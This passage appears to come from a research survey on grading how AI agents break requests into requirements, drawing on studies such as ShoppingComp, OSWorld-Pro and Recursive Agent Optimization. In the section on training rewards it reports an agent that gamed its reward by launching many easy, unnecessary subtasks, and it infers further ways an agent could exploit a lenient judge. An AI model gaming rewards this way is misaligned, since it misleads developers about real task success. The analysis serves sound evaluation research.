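More categories are useful only if graders assign them consistently. Shi, Lin and colleagues tested this in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), using failed agent runs from many benchmarks. An LLM described the cause of each failure in a sentence, and the researchers developed the descriptions into 18 candidate categories, from syntax errors to wrong factual answers. Two panels of three annotators then independently labelled 182 failed runs.

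The panels' overall kappa was 0.66. Twelve categories had a kappa of at least 0.5, and the researchers merged the other six into "Others". An LLM judge reached 0.5 against the human labels on only six of those twelve. The researchers had adjusted its instructions over 14 rounds on the same runs, so its results on new runs could be worse.

A low kappa can result from too few examples rather than a badly defined category. One category on which the judge did poorly had only two examples in the sample, so a single verdict could change the result completely.

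One of the discarded categories covers runs in which the agent's reading of the task was defensible but the test enforced a condition that the instructions didn't state. When grading a breakdown, the equivalent is a gap in the reference rubric rather than a mistake by the agent. Distinguishing the two matters because human reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest candidate tasks as broken, but annotators couldn't do so reliably by reading one run at a time.

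Comparing agents gives better evidence of whether the agent or the rubric is wrong. In several tasks, all 16 combinations of model and software reached the same answer, and the official answer turned out to be wrong. If most agents list the same "incorrect" sub-demand, the benchmark's maintainers should check the rubric before marking the agents wrong.

Graders also need a reference list. *Two Truths and A Lie* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) tested how well LLMs find faults without one. Experts marked the faults in 13 requirements for a robotic device on the International Space Station. Claude Opus 4.7 checked the same requirements 100 times, using a project description and nine quality criteria. In the median run, it found 33% of the faults and raised false alarms on 11% of the points without faults. The paper's abstract gives the share of faults found as 47%, but the results attribute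 that figure to GPT-5, which had a false alarm rate of 24%.

The next table lists the criteria that most closely match mistakes in breaking down a request. The last column contains estimates back-calculated from the published rates.

| Fault in the requirement | Closest mistake in a breakdown | Missed, median | False alarms, median | Number of faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary | Addition | 100% | 17% | 1 |
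| Misstates the underlying need | Distortion | 89% | 0% | 9 |
| Incomplete | Partial coverage | 50% | 9% | 2 |
| Ambiguous | Vague entry | 50% | 33% | 4 |

Only the result for misstated needs is based on more than a few faults. The study had just two incomplete requirements, so the miss rate for them in any run had to be 0%, 50% or 100%, and some runs gave 0% while others gave 100%. The study also graded requirements one at a time, so it didn't test whether a model notices that a requirement is missing. Newer models may do better, although GPT-5.5 found fewer faults than GPT-5 in the study.

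The reference rubric still matters for catching misstated needs. When the model had to work out from the project description what each requirement should say, it missed almost every error. A judge with the rubric only has to notice a difference, such as $200 versus $300.

### Distinctions worth keeping

A distinction is worth recording if graders can apply it reliably and it leads to a different fix. By these two tests, the distinctions compare as follows:

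| Distinction | Can graders apply it? | Does it change the fix? | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered or not covered | Fairly well; human kappa of 0.75 in *SLR-Eval* | Yes | Keep |
| Correct or incorrect sub-demand | Little direct evidence | Yes | Keep, and test the judge on it |
| Omission or distortion | Probably, with links; not tested against people | Yes | Keep |
| Partial coverage or omission | Less well; a middle grade lowered agreement in *ResearchRubrics* | Sometimes | Split the reference item |
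| Ambiguous or otherwise incorrect | Poorly without a reference | Sometimes | Count vague entries as incorrect |
| Agent's mistake or rubric's gap | Poorly from a single run | Yes | Compare agents, then ask a person |

This leaves omissions, distortions and additions as the categories to report. Counting the errors in each category is better than giving each breakdown a single label, because one wrong verdict usually changes a count by one instead of turning a pass into a failure. If a benchmark has only the two yes-or-no tests and no links, the labels "missing only" and "incorrect only" still show where to look first. For breakdowns labelled "both", someone has to read a sample before deciding what to fix.

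## Whether a good breakdown leads to a good result

Counting omissions, distortions and additions helps a developer improve a breakdown, but a better breakdown may not lead to a better result. An agent can list every requirement and still pick the wrong product, and a strong agent may recover from a poor list. Much of the evidence comes from systems that split a question into sub-questions. It applies only indirectly to lists of requirements, because sub-questions are steps to work through rather than conditions the result must meet.

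### Valid sub-questions, wrong answers

Liao, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Decomposition*, tested whether splitting a question helps a model with text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a database query in SQL. Database experts wrote 100 questions about a US government inventory of bridges, with a correct query for each. A model's query counts as correct if it returns the same result as the experts' query.

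The pilot compared three set-ups:

- *Direct*: a model writes the query straight from the question.
- *Selective*: a manager model splits only questions that need two or more stages of calculation.
- *Forced*: the manager splits by default, except for trivial lookups.

After a split, the system writes SQL for each sub-question, and a composer merges the pieces into one query. All three set-ups use the same database description and the same procedure for repairing faulty SQL.

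| Model | Direct | Selective | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 85% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 80% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 86% | 85% | 85% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82% | 79% | 73% |

Splitting never helped overall under this strict scoring, and with GPT-4.1 mini, forced splitting took more than three times as long. But the score differences are small for a sample of 100 questions. For GPT-4.1 mini, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of forced splitting runs from −7.5 to +5.5 points. Strict scoring also rejects harmless differences such as an extra column. When an LLM judge could overrule such rejections, GPT-4.1 mini reached 90% with forced splitting and 88% without it.

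Annotators checked 258 sub-questions from 82 questions that GPT-4.1 mini had split, to find out whether bad sub-questions caused the errors. They judged 250 of them (96.9%) valid, meaning relevant and a logically correct step towards the answer. In 76 of the 82 breakdowns, every sub-question was valid. Liao and colleagues conclude that most errors arise later, when the system writes the partial queries and combines them.

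In their example, the question is which 15 states have the most bridges, and how each ranks by average bridge age and total deck area. Each state should be ranked against all states. The system instead selected the 15 states first and ranked them only against each other, so a state that ranks 30th in the country by average bridge age could appear as number 12. It had identified the right sub-tasks but combined them in the wrong order.

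However, validity corresponds to correctness, and the annotators didn't check coverage. If no sub-question stated that the ranks compare all states, a coverage check against a rubric that included this requirement would have found the fault in the breakdown.

The pilot also doesn't show whether the six breakdowns with an invalid sub-question led to right or wrong answers. With forced splitting, GPT-4.1 mini got 15 of the 100 questions wrong, so invalid sub-questions could explain between none and six of those errors (40%). Even that range is approximate, because the run with the published accuracy split only 72 questions, so the annotators apparently checked a different run.

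A test of the composer is also inconclusive. On two more databases, a stronger Claude model redid merged queries that had failed the system's checks. This added at most two correct answers out of 30 on one database and none out of 32 on the other.

### Tracing failures back to their source

Three studies of question-answering systems attribute failures to particular stages. *PRISM* (Nahid and Rafiei, 2025) describes a system for questions that need several facts, such as which painter who shared a house with Vincent van Gogh married a Danish ceramist. *FARSIQA* (Asl and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) describes a system that answers Persian-language questions about Islam, and *PRoH* (Zai, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that searches a network of facts extracted from documents.

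| | PRISM | FARSIQA | PRoH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures due to the breakdown | 8% | 9.0% | 33% |
| Failures due to writing the final answer | Not given | 54.9% | 43% |
| Failures examined | 100 | 122 | Not given |
| Labelled by | People | An LLM, then human reviewers | Not given |
| If several stages went wrong | Not given | The earliest error counts | Not given |

With so few failures, either true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%, so the difference between 8% and 9.0% is not meaningful. PRoH's 33% is clearly higher, and the design of the systems could explain part of the gap. In PRISM, the models that select evidence receive the original question as well as the sub-questions, so they can make up for a poor sub-question. FARSIQA checks whether it has found enough evidence and writes new sub-questions if not. PRoH also revises its plan, but its sub-questions guide the search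 and some depend on the answers to earlier ones, so an early mistake can affect all the later steps. PRoH also ran on GPT-4o mini, a weaker model than PRISM's GPT-4o.

The studies may also count different things as a bad breakdown. One question given to PRoH was which type of drug doctors often recommend for lowering blood pressure in very old or frail patients "due to its favorable risk-to-benefit ratio". The plan had three sub-questions: first which type doctors recommend, then which specific drugs, and finally what their risk-to-benefit ratio is. Zai and colleagues count this as a planning failure, presumably because the plan should have used the ratio to narrow the choice from the start. But each sub-question is relevant, and the annotators in the text-to-SQL pilot might have called all three valid.

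Counting only the earliest error should increase the breakdown's share of failures, because a run with both a bad breakdown and a badly written answer counts only as a breakdown failure. FARSIQA's share is low despite this rule, at 9.0%, but its labels don't follow the rule consistently. Some failures labelled as retrieval errors came from sub-questions that were too general, so they should have been labelled as breakdown errors. The answer-writing category also includes cases where the model misread the question. Misunderstandings of the request therefore probably caused more than 9.0% of failures. The human reviewers also saw the LLM's label before deciding, which may have influenced them.

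A breakdown step can be essential even if it rarely fails. When Nahid and Rafiei removed the step that writes sub-questions from PRISM, the share of necessary passages it found on MuSiQue, a set of questions needing two to four facts, fell from 83.2% to 68.8%. Removing planning from PRoH lowered the F1 of its answers by only about 3 points, although planning causes a third of its errors. The two drops are on different scales, so their sizes can't be compared directly.

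Each stage's share of the failures also depends on how well the other stages work. If FARSIQA's developers fixed every answer-writing failure and changed nothing else, the breakdown's share of the remaining failures would rise from 9% to 20%.

### Understanding a shopping request and fulfilling it

ShoppingComp offers more direct evidence, because it grades both the requirements an agent lists and the products it recommends. Tou and colleagues report these results:

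| | F1 of the breakdown (%) | F1 of the products (%) | Rubric items the products meet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 97.9 | 30.0 | 68.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.2 | 17.8 | 52.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.5 | 15.8 | 57.1 |
| Grok 4 | 82.7 | 13.2 | 43.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 with thinking | 45.1 | 14.0 | 46.1 |

The product F1 compares an agent's recommendations with a list of products that people have verified. A suitable product that isn't on the list counts as wrong, and even experts score only 30%, so GPT-5.2's 17.8% isn't the share of shoppers it serves well. The last column is a fairer comparison. GPT-5.2's breakdowns covered 89.8% of the reference items, but its products met only 52.1% of the rubric items on average. An agent can therefore identify most of what a user wants and still recommend products that don't meet much of it.

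The answer format may also widen the gap between scores for the breakdown and scores for the product. Agents mark each requirement on their checklist as met or not met. An agent that lists "light enough for a bad back" and marks it as not met because its vacuum is too heavy gets credit for the breakdown but not for the product.

The two F1 scores rise together, with a rank correlation of 0.87 across the nine model set-ups tested through an API. But stronger models tend to be better at both tasks, so this doesn't show that better breakdowns cause better recommendations. DeepSeek-v3.2's breakdown score is about half of Grok 4's, yet its recommendations are slightly better.

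Tou and colleagues say that trouble inferring unstated requirements is a dominant cause of failure. That is hard to reconcile with a recall of about 90%, unless agents often work out the requirements only after choosing the products.

### Following subgoals through a task

ShoppingComp grades the list and the product but not the steps in between. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers those steps for agents that operate a Linux computer through its screen. It has 305 tasks with 2,814 subgoals. An LLM drafted the subgoals and people corrected them, so they are a reference list, not the agent's own breakdown. Within a task, later subgoals depend on earlier ones. For each step in a set of recorded runs, annotators noted which subgoal the step targeted, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step made progress on it or completed it.

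An LLM judge then graded further agents in the same way. It matched the human verdict 94.1% of the time on whether an agent had completed a subgoal, compared with 95.6% for a second person. It was much less reliable on progress, with an F1 of 75% against 94% for the second person.

| Agent | Feasible subgoals completed | Tasks with all feasible subgoals completed | Steps per completed subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|
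| GPT-5.6-Sol | 93.1% | 74.8% | 4.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.7% | 77.7% | 6.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 75.7% | 7.2 |
| Minimax M3 | 52.5% | 28.9% | 21.2 |

GPT-5.6-Sol completed more subgoals than Opus 4.8 but slightly fewer whole tasks, so it must have missed fewer subgoals in each task it failed. Since an early failure blocks later subgoals, GPT-5.6-Sol probably fails more often near the end of a task, and Opus 4.8 more often near the start. The whole-task score doesn't show this difference.

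The step records also help separate misunderstanding from poor execution. If no step targets a subgoal, the agent may have missed the requirement or never got that far. If many steps target it without success, the agent knew what to do but couldn't do it. Only 39% of Minimax M3's clicks made progress, compared with 92.5% of Opus 4.8's. In one run, Minimax M3 tried to close a window but missed the button, an error that a better breakdown wouldn't fix.

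Even a fully successful run can contain problems. Opus 5 completed every subgoal in one task but at one point spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions.

Researchers could extend this method by asking the agent for its own breakdown before it starts and grading that against the same subgoals. They could then check whether agents are more likely to complete the subgoals they listed than the ones they left out.

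### When the grade becomes a training reward

Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, use grades on parts of a task to train agents. Their agents can delegate subtasks to new copies of themselves, which can delegate in turn. The training method is reinforcement learning, which makes behavior more likely if it earns a reward. Each copy's reward is

reward = success on its own task + λ × average success of the subtasks it delegated

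where λ sets the size of the bonus for successful delegation. In a crafting game, a program checks exactly whether a subtask succeeded. For questions about long transcripts and for web research, GPT-5 mini judges it instead. The main experiments used λ = 0.4 for the transcripts and 0 for the other two. The judge's verdict still matters when λ is 0, because it is the reward for the copy that did the subtask.

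On 50 web-research tasks, agents trained this way succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 24% for agents trained to work alone. In the crafting game, rewarding each copy for its own subtask, instead of only for the overall result, raised success from 79% to 89%. Grading subtasks can therefore improve the overall result. But these grades measure whether a copy completed its subtask, not whether it was the right subtask to delegate, so a set of subtasks that covers only half of the task can still earn the full bonus.

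Gandhi and colleagues also saw an agent exploit the reward when they based the bonus on the number of successful subtasks instead of the average. The agent launched many easy, unnecessary subtasks, and its success rate eventually collapsed. This happened in the crafting game, where the checks were exact, so the cause was the reward formula, not a mistaken judge.

Using the average removes the benefit of adding more subtasks, but an agent can still raise its reward by choosing easy ones. With λ = 0.4, an agent that fails its task but delegates one trivial subtask that succeeds gets a reward of 0.4. An agent that fails after delegating two useful but difficult subtasks, one of which succeeds, gets only 0.2. This weakness follows from the formula, but in the experiment, training with the average remained stable over 50 steps.

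If developers rewarded an agent for a judge's grades on its breakdowns, the agent could learn to exploit any mistake the judge makes consistently. Random mistakes would mostly add noise. Only the first row of this table comes from an experiment:

| Weakness in the grading | What the agent could learn | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The reward counts successful subtasks | Delegate many easy, unnecessary subtasks | Observed |
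| The judge passes items that are only partly met | List only the easy half of a compound requirement | Inferred |
| The judge adds its own conditions | Add the same conditions, such as a minimum battery life | Inferred |

Training could also teach an agent to write vague entries that a lenient judge accepts, or to leave out sensible requirements that the rubric lacks. Developers could check for this by having people read a sample of the highest-scoring breakdowns during training. Another warning sign would be grades that rise while the final results don't improve.

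### Replacing the breakdown with a correct one

The direct way to test how much a better breakdown would improve an agent's results is to give the agent a correct one and leave everything else unchanged. Error shares and correlations can't measure that improvement, and removing the breakdown altogether measures only how much having one helps.

Nahid and Rafiei ran this kind of test on a later stage by replacing the evidence PRISM retrieved with the correct evidence. The table shows how often the model's answer exactly matched the reference answer.

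| Questions | PRISM's evidence | Correct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 54.2% | 64.8% |
| MuSiQue | 31.2% | 38.8% |

Perfect evidence would therefore add about 8 to 11 points, and over a third of the HotpotQA answers would still not match.

For the vacuum request, an equivalent experiment would run the same shopping agent several times with different lists:

| List given to the agent | What the comparison measures |
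|---|---|
| Its own breakdown, reworded | Baseline, including any effect of being handed a list |
| The correct breakdown | The most that a better breakdown could add |
| The correct breakdown without the weight limit | The cost of that omission |
| The correct breakdown plus a HEPA filter | The cost of that addition |

If the agent still recommends heavy vacuums when its list includes a weight limit, the problem lies in the search or the final choice. If it stops recommending them, the missing requirement was the cause. The same test could locate the error in the bridge example. If the composer still ranks only 15 states when its sub-questions explicitly call for ranking all of them, the error is in the composer.

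The agent may also ignore the list it receives, in which case the results would understate the value of a good breakdown. Step records like those in OSWorld-Pro would show whether the agent acted on each requirement.
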